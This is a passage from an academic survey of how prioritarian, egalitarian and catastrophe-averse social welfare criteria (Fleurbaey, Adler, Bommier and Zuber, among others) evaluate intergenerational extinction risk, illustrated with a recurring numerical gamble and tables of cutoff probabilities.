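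Alexandrie discusses a counterexample from Toby Ord that makes the problem worse. The first prospect gives two people 4 each if a fair coin lands heads and 100 each if it lands tails. The second gives one of them 36 and the other 49 for certain. The first guarantees equality and gives each person an expected utility of 52, which is more than either gets from the second. But if the ex post prioritarian ranks prospects by the expected sum of the square roots of people's utilities, the first scores 12 and the second 13. The ex post prioritarian therefore chooses the option that is less equal and also worse for both people in expectation.

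Adler and Nils Holtug have replied that prioritarians place no intrinsic weight on inequality, so this should trouble them no more than any other violation of ex ante Pareto. Alexandrie objects that the same reasoning would let a utilitarian dismiss every complaint about distribution.

A more direct reply is that extra caution about risk is part of what priority for the worse off means. On this view, moving someone from 0 to 4 matters more per unit than moving them from 4 to 9, even if they are the only person in the world. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, defines the view in these terms and defends its key principle, but concludes that the view as a whole fails. The reply is consistent, but it changes the case for caution about extinction, because the evaluator can no longer appeal to fairness between generations and has to maintain that a risk can be worse overall than it is for any of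 the people who face it.

Adler and colleagues offer a third defence, which is that the alternatives have costs too. They show that no ranking can satisfy all three of these principles:

- If people are certain to end up equal, prospects with the same expected utility for everyone are equally good.
- In each state, sharing a fixed total equally is better than sharing it unequally.
- The unconcerned do not affect the ranking.

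Suppose Ann gets 2 on heads and 0 on tails, and Bob can have either the same prospect or the reverse. If he has the same prospect, the first principle implies that this is as good as a sure 1 for each. The second implies that a sure 1 for each is better than one of them getting 2 and the other 0. So it is better for Bob to get 2 on heads, as Ann does. By the third principle, this must still be better if Ann gets 2 on tails instead. But the first two principles imply that it would then be better for Bob to get 2 on tails.

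Ex post prioritarians give up the first principle. Fleurbaey's own revision of the formula, which converts each outcome into an equally distributed equivalent before averaging, violates the third. Adler and colleagues add that swapping Bob's results between two equally likely states changes nobody's expected utility. The swap leaves the ex post sum unchanged, as it would an ex ante evaluation, but it changes the value given by Fleurbaey's formula.

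This makes the sum a reasonable choice for someone who cares most that today's decisions not depend on the dead. But it gives the nine later generations no reason to accept a cutoff of 1/3 when each of them would accept 5/9.

### Saving for an uncertain future

In the cases so far, avoiding the risk has not made the present generation worse off. When it does, giving priority to the worse off can count against avoiding the risk. The first two rows below repeat the two-generation cases used earlier for the ex ante approach. In the third, avoiding the risk leaves the present generation with almost nothing.

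| Caution (present, future) | Gamble (present, future) | Plain sum | Ex ante, square roots | Ex post, square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25, 6.25 | 4, 9 or 0 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.333 |
| 9, 4 | 12.25, 9 or 0 | 0.917 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.25, 9 | 4, 9 or 0 | 0.417 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

When caution carries no risk, the ex post cutoff is never higher than the ex ante cutoff for the same φ, because applying a concave transformation before averaging never raises the gamble's score. But the third row shows that an ex post evaluator can tolerate more extinction risk than a utilitarian if the burden of safety falls on people who are badly off.

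Adler and Treich (2016), in *Consumption, Risk and Prioritarianism*, study a related question, which is how much a generation should consume when it does not know how much there will be for the next. A planner divides a cake of unknown size between two generations. The first takes an amount c, and the second gets whatever remains. Both have the same utility function u, with diminishing returns to consumption, and the planner does not discount the future. If the size w were certain, every rule would divide the cake equally. Under risk, the planner chooses c to maximise one of three sums, where E stands for the expected value:

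- utilitarian: u(c) + E[u(w − c)]
- ex ante: φ(u(c)) + φ(E[u(w − c)])
- ex post: φ(u(c)) + E[φ(u(w − c))]

Adler and Treich prove that the ex ante planner consumes at least as much now as the utilitarian if u has decreasing absolute risk aversion, meaning that people mind a gamble of a given size less as they get richer. The utilitarian saves extra as a precaution, which raises the second generation's expected utility above the first's. The ex ante planner reduces this inequality by moving some consumption back to the present.

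The ex post planner consumes no more than the ex ante planner if φ has a non-negative third derivative, as the usual choices do. The ex post planner saves more than a utilitarian planner if applying φ strengthens the precautionary motive. Applying φ does this when φ and u are both power functions with exponents between 0 and 1, but it can fail to do so at low consumption if φ is a negative exponential.

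For example, suppose the cake is equally likely to be 8 or 24, and that u and φ are both square roots.

| Planner | First generation | Second, small cake | Second, large cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 5.24 | 2.76 | 18.76 |
| Utilitarian | 5.44 | 2.56 | 18.56 |
| Ex ante | 5.80 | 2.20 | 18.20 |

Adler and Treich conclude that, for climate policy, concern for the worse off strengthens the precautionary case for consuming less energy today under the ex post approach but weakens it under the ex ante approach. They find the same ordering, under similar conditions, when there are three generations and the planner learns the cake's size after the first generation has eaten. In that version, however, the ex ante planner has a reason to revise the plan after learning the size, as in Diamond's coin example.

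The model assumes that both generations will exist, and the ordering can change if the second might not. Suppose the cake has a known size of 100 but the second generation has only a 1/2 chance of existing, whatever the first one does. If non-existence still counts as 0 and both functions are square roots, the utilitarian leaves 20 for the second generation, the ex post planner 28 and the ex ante planner 39. Savings help most in the bad state of Adler and Treich's model, where the cake is small, but they help nobody if the bad state is extinction. The ex ante planner still compensates the second generation for its poor prospects by leaving it more in case it exists.

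## Expected value of an inequality-adjusted outcome

The ex post sum ranks a sure 4 each above a fair coin toss that gives two people either 9 each or 0 each, even though both prefer the toss. To avoid this, Fleurbaey applies φ within each outcome but converts the result back into units of utility before averaging across states.

The conversion uses the equally distributed equivalent, or EDE. For an outcome in which n people have utilities u₁ to uₙ, it is

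e = φ⁻¹( [φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ)] / n ).

With the square root as φ, calculating e means averaging the square roots and squaring the result. The expected equally distributed equivalent (EEDE) criterion ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of e. In the coin toss, e is 9 on heads and 0 on tails, so its expected value is 4.5 and the evaluator lets the two people go ahead. The same change reverses the ranking in Toby Ord's example. A coin toss that gives both people 4 or both people 100 now scores 52, while a certain 36 for one person and 49 for the other scores 42.25.

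The running gamble has three possible outcomes, counting the safe path.

| Outcome | Sum of square roots | Average | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Survival | 29 | 2.9 | 8.41 |
| Extinction | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The evaluator accepts the gamble if

8.41(1 − q) + 0.04q ≥ 4, so q ≤ 4.41/8.37, or about 0.527.

This cutoff is far above the ex post sum's cutoff of 1/3 and just below the 5/9 that each later generation would accept. It falls short of 5/9 because the present generation's utility is fixed at 4. That fixed utility creates inequality in both states of the gamble, lowering the EDE from 9 to 8.41 if the later generations survive and raising it from 0 to only 0.04 if they do not. If the present generation also got 9 or 0, the cutoff would be exactly 5/9.

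The choice of φ also matters much less than it did under the ex post sum.

| φ | Ex post sum | EEDE |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.333 | 0.527 |
| Fourth root | 0.184 | 0.521 |
| Logarithm | 0 | 0.518 |

### Three principles that lead to the formula

Fleurbaey does not simply propose the criterion. He derives it from statewise dominance and two restricted versions of the Pareto principle:

- *Pareto for no risk:* if neither prospect involves risk, the one that gives everyone more utility is better.
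- *Pareto for equal risk:* if everyone is certain to end up equal under both prospects, the one that gives everyone a higher expected utility is better.

His Theorem 1 states that anyone who accepts these principles must prefer the prospect with the higher expected EDE. If the evaluator's ranking is also continuous, prospects with the same expected EDE are equally good.

The proof has three steps, which the running gamble illustrates. Pareto for no risk guarantees that every outcome has an EDE. An equal distribution at 10 is better for everyone than the survival outcome, and an equal distribution at 3 is worse for everyone, so the ranking must switch at some level between 3 and 10. There is only one such level, because a higher equal distribution is always better than a lower one. For an evaluator who uses the square root, the level is 8.41.

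Next, dominance allows the evaluator to replace each outcome with its equal counterpart. A prospect that gives all ten generations 8.41 in one state and 0.04 in the other is as good as the original gamble, because it is as good in each state. All ten generations are equally well off in each state of this new prospect, so Pareto for equal risk applies, and the evaluator must rank the prospect by their shared expected utility, 8.41(1 − q) + 0.04q.

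The averaging across states follows from the individuals' own expected utilities and Pareto for equal risk, so the evaluator does not need to assume social expected utility. The theorem does not determine how much inequality aversion e reflects, and if e is the average utility, the criterion is utilitarian.

Some people resist Pareto for equal risk because bad luck means catastrophe when a whole population takes a risk together. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition comes from imagining that a disaster for one generation would endanger the next. His model already counts every future generation in the population, so it leaves out no further victims. The same reply applies to the running gamble, where nine zeros already represent the loss of the later generations. Adding extra caution because extinction is such a large loss would count those zeros twice.

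### What correlation changes

The EEDE criterion agrees with ex ante criteria when everyone shares one fate and with ex post criteria when the final distribution is known in advance. Fleurbaey compares four prospects that each give both Ann and Bob an expected utility of 2.

| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Ex post sum | EEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Shared toss | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
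| Toss for Ann only | 4, 2 | 0, 2 | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| Opposite tosses | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2 | 1 |

An ex ante evaluator is indifferent among all four, and the ex post sum is the same for the shared toss and the opposite tosses. The EEDE evaluator treats the shared toss as no worse than no risk and ranks the opposite tosses last.

Expected EDE distinguishes between a lottery and a shared gamble, as the full-information argument requires. Under the lottery that gives five later generations 9 and leaves four at 0, the EDE for all ten generations is 2.89 whichever four lose, so the evaluator prefers the safe path. A shared gamble with q at 4/9 gives each later generation the same odds as the lottery, but its expected EDE is 4.69, so the evaluator accepts it.

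Insurance is a practical case in which the final distribution is known. Suppose that people with a low risk of illness are poorer than those with a high risk, and the government cannot tell them apart. If it makes everyone buy full insurance on the same terms, the poor subsidise the rich and, if enough people are high-risk, have lower expected utility than before. An ex ante egalitarian therefore rejects the scheme. But without it, the poor who fall ill end up worst off, and the scheme helps them, so an EEDE evaluator who is averse enough to inequality will approve of it, as will a similar evaluator who uses the ex post sum.

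Fleurbaey also applies the criterion to a hazard that threatens two people, each with a 1/2 chance of dying. Suppose each has a lifetime utility of 9 if they survive and 4 if they die. With square roots, the hazard reduces the expected EDE by 2.75 if exactly one of them is certain to die, by 2.625 if their risks are independent, and by 2.5 if either both die or neither does. The expected number of deaths is 1 in all three cases, and the ex ante formula and the ex post sum each give the same value in all three. Fleurbaey finds it natural to rank the case with exactly one death as the worst, but concedes that it is less intuitive to rank the case where both or neither die as the mildest.

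### Weights based on rank

An EEDE evaluator who uses the square root defers fully to people's expected utilities only when everyone is sure to be equal. Fleurbaey identifies a family of EEDE criteria that defer more often. In each state, the evaluator lines people up from worst off to best off, then takes the expected utility at each rank, whoever happens to occupy it, and computes

G = α₁E(u₍₁₎) + … + αₙE(u₍ₙ₎),

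where u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility and u₍ₙ₎ the highest. The weights are positive, and they fall as rank rises if the evaluator is averse to inequality. These are the ex post generalised Gini criteria, named after a common measure of income inequality. Fleurbaey's Theorem 3 shows that they are the only continuous and impartial rankings that satisfy dominance and respect expected utilities whenever nobody overtakes anybody else from one state to another.

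For example, suppose the present generation has 4 in any case. The later generations can either have 6 for certain or take a gamble that gives them 4 with probability q and 9 otherwise. Because they never have less than the present generation, a Gini evaluator accepts the gamble up to q = 0.6, as the later generations themselves would. The evaluator who uses the square root accepts it only up to q = 0.596.

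The running gamble does not fit this condition, because the present generation is the worst off if the others survive and the best off if they don't. If the weights fall in steps of one from 10 for the worst-off generation to 1 for the best-off, the safe path scores 220, survival 445 and extinction 4. The cutoff is then 225/441, or about 0.510.

Fleurbaey's Theorem 2 covers evaluators who give the worse off absolute priority. In place of continuity, it assumes that when one person is better off than another in every state, any gain to the worse-off person justifies any loss to the other that does not reverse their positions. The result is ex post leximin, which compares the expected value of the lowest utility and uses the second-lowest only to break a tie. The lowest utility is 4 on the safe path. Under the gamble, it is 4 or 0, with an expected value of 4(1 − q), so the evaluator refuses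 the gamble for any q above zero. Under ex ante leximin, the evaluator accepts the gamble for q up to 5/9.

This refusal depends on how well off the present generation is. If it had 6 under both options, the lowest utility after survival would also be 6, and the leximin cutoff would rise to 1/3. At 9 or more, the cutoff would be 5/9. By contrast, an evaluator who uses the square root becomes slightly more cautious as the present generation becomes better off. Neither change depends on the odds facing the people who bear the risk.

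### The utilities of the dead

If the present generation's fixed utility can change the verdict, so can that of anyone else the gamble does not affect. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, illustrate this with Robinson Crusoe, who wants to climb a tree while Friday is on the other side of the island. If Robinson will be worse off than Friday whether or not he falls, or better off either way, an evaluator who maximises the expected value of the lowest utility lets him decide for himself. But if he will be worse off than Friday only if he falls, climbing lowers that expected value, and the evaluator objects.

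The people with no stake in the running gamble include everyone who has already died. Suppose ten past generations each had a utility of 1. Counting all twenty generations, the EDE is 2.25 on the safe path, 3.80 after survival and 0.36 after extinction. Including the past generations lowers the cutoff from 0.527 to 0.451, although nothing society does can affect them.

| Criterion | Present and later generations | With ten past generations at 1 |
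|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| Ex ante, square roots | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| EEDE, square roots | 0.527 | 0.451 |
| EEDE, Gini weights falling by 1 per rank | 0.510 | 0.424 |
| Ex post sum, square roots | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Ex post leximin | 0 | 0 |

For the square root, a short formula shows how far this effect can go. Let T be the sum of the square roots of the utilities of everyone the gamble leaves unaffected. The later generations add 18 to this sum on the safe path, 27 if they survive and 0 if they do not. The EDEs are therefore proportional to (T + 18)², (T + 27)² and T², and the cutoff is

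q = (2T + 45) / (6T + 81).

If T is 0, the cutoff is 5/9. The present generation alone makes T equal to 2, and ten ancestors at 1 raise it to 12. With a hundred such ancestors, the cutoff is 0.359. As T grows without limit, the cutoff approaches 1/3, which is the ex post sum's cutoff. When most of the people counted are unaffected, the EDE varies little between states. φ⁻¹ is almost linear over such a narrow range, so the conversion that was supposed to remove the extra caution has almost no effect.

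So the criterion respects a risk that later generations share only if the evaluator counts few people outside the group. Better lives in the past also make the criterion more risk-averse about the future. If the ten past generations had utilities of 4 instead of 1, the cutoff would be 0.418.

### From shared risks back to utilitarianism

One way to stop this is to strengthen Pareto for equal risk so that it also covers part of a population. If some people share an equal risk and everyone else is unaffected and faces no risk, the evaluator would have to respect the expected utility of those at risk. This principle settles the running gamble at 5/9, because the later generations share one fate and the present generation has 4 whatever happens.

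But it rules out inequality aversion altogether. The following prospects, adapted from an example of Fleurbaey's, show the problem for the square root.

| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect J | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Prospect K | 9, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Prospect L | 6.5, 6.5 | 1.3, 1.3 |

K is better than J by the stronger principle, because Ann expects more under K (4.5) and Bob is unaffected. J is better than L, because Ann and Bob are equal under both and each expects only 3.9 under L. K is therefore better than L. But the EDE of K's outcome is 6.25 on heads and 1 on tails, so L has the better outcome however the coin lands, and L is better than K by dominance.

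Fleurbaey's Theorem 4 generalises the point. If an evaluator accepts dominance and respects equal risks taken by any subgroup, there are weights such that a prospect is better whenever its weighted sum of expected utilities is higher. To see why, suppose that only one person faces a risk. The evaluator must value it at that person's expected utility, so e must be a straight-line function of each person's utility when the others' utilities are fixed. The remaining conditions rule out terms that multiply different people's utilities together, which leaves a weighted sum. The result is stronger than Harsanyi's theorem because it assumes dominance instead of social expected utility and needs only a narrow form of ex ante Pareto. Fleurbaey also shows that requiring respect for a group's risk only when the unaffected people are past generations still excludes aversion to inequality between generations.

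He considers the theorem a serious challenge to his criterion, because the full-information argument against ex ante Pareto does not apply when the people concerned all win or all lose. He gives four reasons why the challenge might be less serious.

One defence is that inequality between generations may be a legitimate concern even if the earlier ones are dead. Under a Gini criterion, the evaluator objects to later generations' risks only if bad luck could leave them worse off than their ancestors. Fleurbaey compares this to familiar principles of sustainability. The defence is reasonable for the Gini family, but it does not cover the square root. In the example where later generations choose between a sure 6 and a gamble on 9 or 4, adding ten ancestors at 1 lowers the cutoff from 0.596 to 0.583, although no later generation could fall anywhere near 1. The comparison with sustainability is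 also weaker for extinction. Descendants who live worse lives than their ancestors have suffered a decline, whereas people who never exist fall below their ancestors only because the evaluator has scored non-existence at 0.

Another argument is that the position of unaffected people is somewhat informative. Fleurbaey and Zuber develop this into a case for rejecting separability, the requirement that unaffected people make no difference to the evaluation. They suggest that Friday can be ignored if he is the worst off in every state or in none, but not if he is the worst off only when Robinson stays in the tree. This explains why an evaluator who cares about the lowest utility will consider Friday, but it doesn't give Robinson, who harms nobody, a reason to stay on the ground.

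A more practical response is to leave past generations out of the calculation, but the verdict then depends on when the evaluator makes it. If q is 0.54, the EEDE evaluator rejects the running gamble today. If society could postpone the choice until the present generation had died, the evaluator would count only the nine later generations, for whom the cutoff is 5/9, and would accept the same gamble. Fleurbaey expects such reversals to be rare, because most real choices affect the people who are alive when society makes them. That is a fair point about climate policy, where the living pay for precautions, but the running gamble is the kind of exception he has in mind.

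Finally, he argues that a criterion is used to evaluate prospects and does not dictate what society should allow. A risk may create regrettable inequality, but preventing people from taking it may leave them equally miserable, so even an inequality-averse evaluator may prefer to let them take it.

### Attempts to keep the dead out

Fleurbaey and Zuber consider a weaker requirement, under which the ranking can depend on the number of people who face no risk but not on their utilities. Together with the principles behind Theorem 1, impartiality and continuity, this requirement leaves only utilitarianism and a rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them. If the ranking must also ignore how many people have lived, Theorem 4 applies again. The Gini criteria avoid the conflict if each generation is certain to be better off than the one before, because the dead then always occupy the lowest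 ranks. If non-existence scores 0, the possibility of extinction violates this condition.

In *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, Fleurbaey and colleagues describe the egalitarian's choice as one between three evils: irrationality, paternalism and non-separability. Fleurbaey's earlier model assumed that an outcome's value in a state depends only on what happens in that state. Their new model also lets it depend on what each person might have had in other states, so fair chances can count. This makes dominance much less demanding. The new model also doesn't assume that people judge their own prospects by expected utility.

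The extra freedom does not remove the conflict. If the evaluator respects separability even for subgroups that share an equal risk, the social value of a prospect must be a sum of separate terms, one for each person in each state. If the evaluator also defers to people's own judgment of their prospects when everyone is certain to be equal, each person's terms must add up to a function of how that person values their own prospect. Because the terms are separate, this also holds when people end up unequal, so the evaluator can respond only to inequality between prospects. For people who judge their prospects by expected utility, this is the ex ante formula, with its cutoff of 5/9. Fleurbaey and colleagues conclude that easing the conflict requires relaxing separability.

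Adler and colleagues face the same conflict and keep separability, so anyone who uses the square root must accept a cutoff of 1/3. Someone who wants both 5/9 and independence from the dead can be a utilitarian, or can adopt the ex ante approach and accept that it violates dominance.

### People with different attitudes to risk

All the results so far use the same numbers to compare people's lives and to represent their attitudes to risk. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) separates the two. Each person has a level of well-being that the evaluator can compare with other people's, and a utility function that shows how willing that person is to gamble with well-being. The evaluator first replaces the outcome in each state with an equally good outcome in which everyone has the same well-being. The evaluator then finds each person's *certainty equivalent* for this equalised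 prospect, which is the sure level of well-being they would consider just as good. Finally, the evaluator ranks the resulting lists of sure levels.

Suppose that the 4s and 9s in the running gamble measure well-being and that q is 0.4. The equalised prospect then gives everyone 8.41 with probability 0.6 and 0.04 with probability 0.4. A risk-neutral person considers this as good as a sure 5.06 and would choose it over the safe path's 4. Someone whose utility is the square root of well-being considers it only as good as a sure 3.31 and would refuse it. If everyone had that utility function, the cutoff for q would be 1/3. A utilitarian would agree, because the sum of utilities would be the sum of square roots. The ex post sum gives the same cutoff, but here the caution comes from people's own attitudes to risk.

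When people's attitudes to risk differ, the evaluator needs a way to combine them. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that ranking lists of certainty equivalents in the same way as riskless outcomes can lead to incoherence. Suppose there are three equally likely states, and two people who are as well off as each other in every state. One cares only about the worst case and the other is risk-neutral.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Certainty equivalents | Sum of their square roots |
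|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect F | 1 | 3 | 296 | 1 and 100 | 11 |
| Prospect G | 0 | 20 | 297 | 0 and 105.67 | 10.28 |

The evaluator prefers F, but knows they would prefer G after learning whether state 3 has occurred, whatever the answer. If it has occurred, G is better, 297 to 296. If it has not, the certainty equivalents are 1 and 2 for F and 0 and 10 for G, and G is again better.

Requiring social expected utility prevents this. Combined with Pareto for equal risk, this requirement gives a result close to Harsanyi's theorem, in which the evaluator maximises a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, calculated from the equalised prospect rather than the real one. This result does not determine the weights. If some people in the running gamble are risk-neutral and others have square-root utility, the cutoff can lie anywhere from 1/3 to 0.527, depending on how much weight each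 group gets.

Fleurbaey and Zuber also consider a stronger Pareto principle, which applies when people unanimously prefer an equal risk to an unequal certainty or the reverse. They combine it with social expected utility, a mild preference for equality and the condition that attitudes to risk do not affect the ranking of riskless outcomes. The evaluator must then maximise the expected utility that the most risk-averse person would get from the lowest level of well-being in each state. This lowers the cutoff in the running gamble to 0. Readers who find this extreme priority for the worst off implausible can relax either the Pareto principle or social expected utility.

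### Paying to make a catastrophe less likely

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the possibility of catastrophic climate change makes it hard to limit how much society should spend on the future. He considered transferring consumption to later generations. His argument prompted Fleurbaey and Zuber to apply the version with weighted expected utilities to a different question, which is how much the present generation should pay to reduce the probability of a catastrophe that would strike the next generation.

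In their model, the next generation exists even after the catastrophe, so applying it to extinction means keeping the provisional score of 0. *Discounting, beyond Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2015) extends the EEDE approach to populations of different sizes. The table below assumes one person per generation, neutrality about risk and a 10% chance of catastrophe. The last three columns show how much utility each evaluator would take from the present generation per percentage point of risk reduction, for small reductions.

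| Present | Next generation, no catastrophe | Next generation, catastrophe | Utilitarian | EEDE, square roots | EEDE, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.044 |

The first two rows illustrate Fleurbaey and Zuber's main finding. Suppose inequality aversion is stronger than people's own aversion to risk. Society should then pay more than a utilitarian would to protect the next generation from a catastrophe if that generation would be much worse off than the present one with the catastrophe and about equally well off without it. Society should pay less if the catastrophe would only bring the next generation down to the present one's level, because the people paying are then never better off than those they protect.

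The third row uses the utilities from the running gamble, and the two effects almost cancel. Extinction would be very unequal, but survival would make the next generation richer than the one that sacrificed for its safety. If the probability of catastrophe rises to 50%, the utilitarian would still give up 0.090, but the evaluator who uses the square root would give up 0.120, because the present generation is then more likely to end up as the better-off one, and taking from it matters less in that case.

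The maximin evaluator would reject the running gamble at any positive probability of extinction, yet in the third row would pay only half as much as a utilitarian to reduce a risk that already exists. Both results follow from the fact that the present generation's 4 is the lowest utility if the next generation survives, so the evaluator gives no weight to the difference between a future at 4 and a future at 9. That difference is the gamble's only attraction, and it is also more than half of the value that a utilitarian would be paying to protect.

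## Risks that strike all generations together

The ex ante formula and the ex post sum do not depend on whether people face a risk together or separately, while an EEDE evaluator mildly prefers that they face it together. Many people have the opposite intuition, that a risk of losing everyone at once is worse than the same individual risks faced separately. The formal debate about this intuition began with hazards that kill a few people, and economists later applied it to the end of the world.

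### Catastrophe avoidance and risk equity

Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that two attitudes to hazards that could kill members of the public conflict with each other. *Catastrophe avoidance* means preferring a likelier small loss of life to a less likely large one when the expected number of deaths is the same, such as a 10% chance of 10 deaths rather than a 1% chance of 100. *Risk equity* means preferring to spread the risk of death evenly between people.

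Two people are enough to see why. Suppose they have independent probabilities of death p₁ and p₂, and the evaluator assigns the values v₀, v₁ and v₂ to no deaths, one death and two deaths. The expected value is

v₀ + (p₁ + p₂)(v₁ − v₀) + p₁p₂(v₀ + v₂ − 2v₁).

Moving risk from one person to the other leaves p₁ + p₂ unchanged, but p₁p₂ is largest when the risks are equal. If one person is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one person dies. If each has an independent 1/2 chance of dying, there is a 1/4 chance that both die and a 1/4 chance that neither does. So anyone who favours equal risks must think that v₀ + v₂ is greater than 2v₁, which means preferring an even chance of two deaths or none to the certainty of one death. A catastrophe avoider has the opposite preference and would concentrate the risk on one person.

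The conflict depends on the two people's risks being independent. If a coin toss decides which of them dies, their chances are equal but they cannot both die, so a catastrophe avoider has no objection. An evaluator who only counts deaths sees no benefit in the toss, because one person dies with or without it. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, therefore distinguished ex ante risk equity, which concerns the fairness of the process, from ex post risk equity. In the models of extinction below, risk equity means a preference for people to share the same fate, which is the opposite of catastrophe avoidance.

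In *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, Fishburn (1984) analysed six equity axioms for a society of two people. The axioms concern how to spread a fixed expected number of deaths over the four possible outcomes, from both people living to both dying. Fishburn worked out which axioms are compatible, so there is more than one coherent idea of an equitable risk.

Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for everyone. In a population of 1,000, the independent risks would give about a 37% chance of no deaths and a 26% chance of two or more. The study's results suggest that most people are catastrophe avoiders, which implies that they would choose the certain death. But both options have an expected toll of one death, so this is weak evidence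 about how people would judge a threat to humanity.

### Deferring to people only on independent risks

Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, extended the idea from deaths to the existence of whole generations. In their model, generations follow one another without overlapping, each counts as one person, and the world ends at some unknown finite date. Non-existence has a utility of 0. A social planner satisfies social expected utility and three axioms:

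- *Restricted Pareto:* when the generations' risks are independent of one another, a prospect is better if it is better for some generation and worse for none.
- *Independence of the utilities of the dead:* the ranking of prospects for later generations does not depend on how well earlier ones lived.
- *Anonymity:* in riskless cases, rearranging the same utilities among generations makes no difference.

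The first axiom lets the planner depart from people's own preferences when they share a risk. Bommier and Zuber argue that a planner should care about people's individual happiness and also coordinate their behaviour to avoid undesirable social outcomes. They quote Fishburn's remark that diversifying social risk would be particularly "appealing if the fate of the human race were at stake".

They prove that the planner must value outcomes either by the plain sum of utilities or by

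U = (1/ε)[1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)(1 − εu₃)…],

where ε is a non-zero constant and εu is always less than 1. As ε approaches 0, the formula approaches the plain sum. If the planner also had to respect people's preferences about shared risks, only the plain sum would remain, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

The product comes from the second and third axioms. With two generations, the first one's utility cannot change the ranking of prospects for the second, so it can only shift and rescale the value of the second one's utility. This means that U = u₁ + b(u₁)u₂ for some positive function b. By anonymity, swapping the utilities leaves the value unchanged, so u₁ + b(u₁)u₂ = u₂ + b(u₂)u₁. Rearranging gives

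(1 − b(u₁))/u₁ = (1 − b(u₂))/u₂.

This holds for any pair of non-zero utilities, so both sides must equal a constant, ε. Therefore b(u₁) = 1 − εu₁, and

U = u₁ + u₂ − εu₁u₂.

The last term makes the planner sensitive to correlation between generations' outcomes. In the table below, each of two generations gets 9 with probability 1/2 and 0 otherwise.

| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0 | ε = −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
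| They share one fate | 6.98 | 9 | 11.03 |
| Their risks are independent | 7.99 | 9 | 10.01 |
| Exactly one of them gets 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

When the risks are independent, the expected value of u₁u₂ is the product of the two expected utilities, 20.25, and the planner follows the generations' own preferences. When the risks are perfectly correlated, the expected value of u₁u₂ doubles to 40.5. The planner counts this increase as a loss if ε is positive and as a gain if ε is negative.

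A positive ε also means catastrophe avoidance. If every generation has the same utility u, then N generations are worth (1/ε)[1 − (1 − εu)ᴺ], and each adds a fraction εu less than the one before. If u is 4 and ε is 0.05, the first generation adds 4, the second 3.2 and the third 2.56. The planner is therefore averse to risk about how many generations there will be. Bommier and Zuber call εu the "index of catastrophe avoidance". If ε is negative, each generation adds more than the last, and the planner is attracted to this risk.

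### The gamble with nine generations at stake

In the running gamble, the present generation contributes the factor 1 − 4ε to every outcome, so it cancels. A planner with ε at 0.05 accepts if

(1 − q)(1 − 0.55⁹) ≥ 1 − 0.8⁹, so q ≤ 0.130.

With ε at −0.05, the cutoff is 0.848. The difference depends on how many generations share the risk.

| ε | One later generation | Two | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
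| 0.05 | 0.556 | 0.484 | 0.130 |
| 0.01 | 0.556 | 0.544 | 0.463 |
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| −0.01 | 0.556 | 0.566 | 0.639 |
| −0.05 | 0.556 | 0.601 | 0.848 |

If there is only one later generation, nobody shares its risk and every planner accepts up to 5/9.

The catastrophe avoider is so cautious about nine generations because a positive ε caps the value of the future. With ε at 0.05, no future can be worth more than 20, however long or prosperous it is. The safe path is already worth 17.9. Survival after the gamble would raise this only to 19.9, while extinction would reduce it to 4.

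Both kinds of planner override the expected interests of the people at risk. If q is 0.3, each later generation expects 6.3 instead of 4, but the planner with ε at 0.05 refuses the risk. If q is 0.8, each expects 1.8 instead of 4, but the planner with ε at −0.05 accepts it. In this model, risk equity therefore leads the planner to seek out shared risks even when they are against everyone's expected interests.

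Restricted Pareto cannot prevent either result. Generations cannot face independent risks of never existing, because if one generation does not exist, neither do its successors. The axiom therefore protects their preferences about independent risks to their living standards, but not their preferences about extinction.

### Discounting by a planner who fears extinction

Economists usually discount the welfare of later generations by 1% to 5% a year. Critics object that this treats people unequally because of when they are born. In the 1970s, Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal argued that if the world has a probability p of ending in each period, even an impartial utilitarian should discount at the rate p, because later generations might not exist to benefit. Bommier and Zuber reply that justifying the usual rates this way requires implausible pessimism. If the world had a 5% chance of ending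 each year, it would more likely than not end within 14 years.

Their own model adds another source of discounting. Suppose that the only uncertainty is when the world will end and that nothing the planner does affects it. Expected social value then gives each generation's utility a weight that shrinks by 1 − p for every period the world has to survive and by 1 − εu for every earlier generation. If consumption is constant, moving a small benefit one period later multiplies its value by (1 − p)(1 − εu). The discount rate is therefore

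ρ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − εu) = p + (1 − p)εu.

If p is 0.001 and εu is 0.02, the discount rate is 2.1% per period, compared with 0.1% for a utilitarian. At that rate, a small increase in consumption 100 periods from now counts 12% as much as one today, whereas a utilitarian would count it 90% as much.

Reducing p to 0.00001 lowers the rate only to 2.0%. Bommier and Zuber explain that as p falls, the end of the world becomes less likely but destroys more. The expected number of generations is roughly 1/p, so in this example it rises from 1,000 to 100,000, and the larger loss offsets the lower probability.

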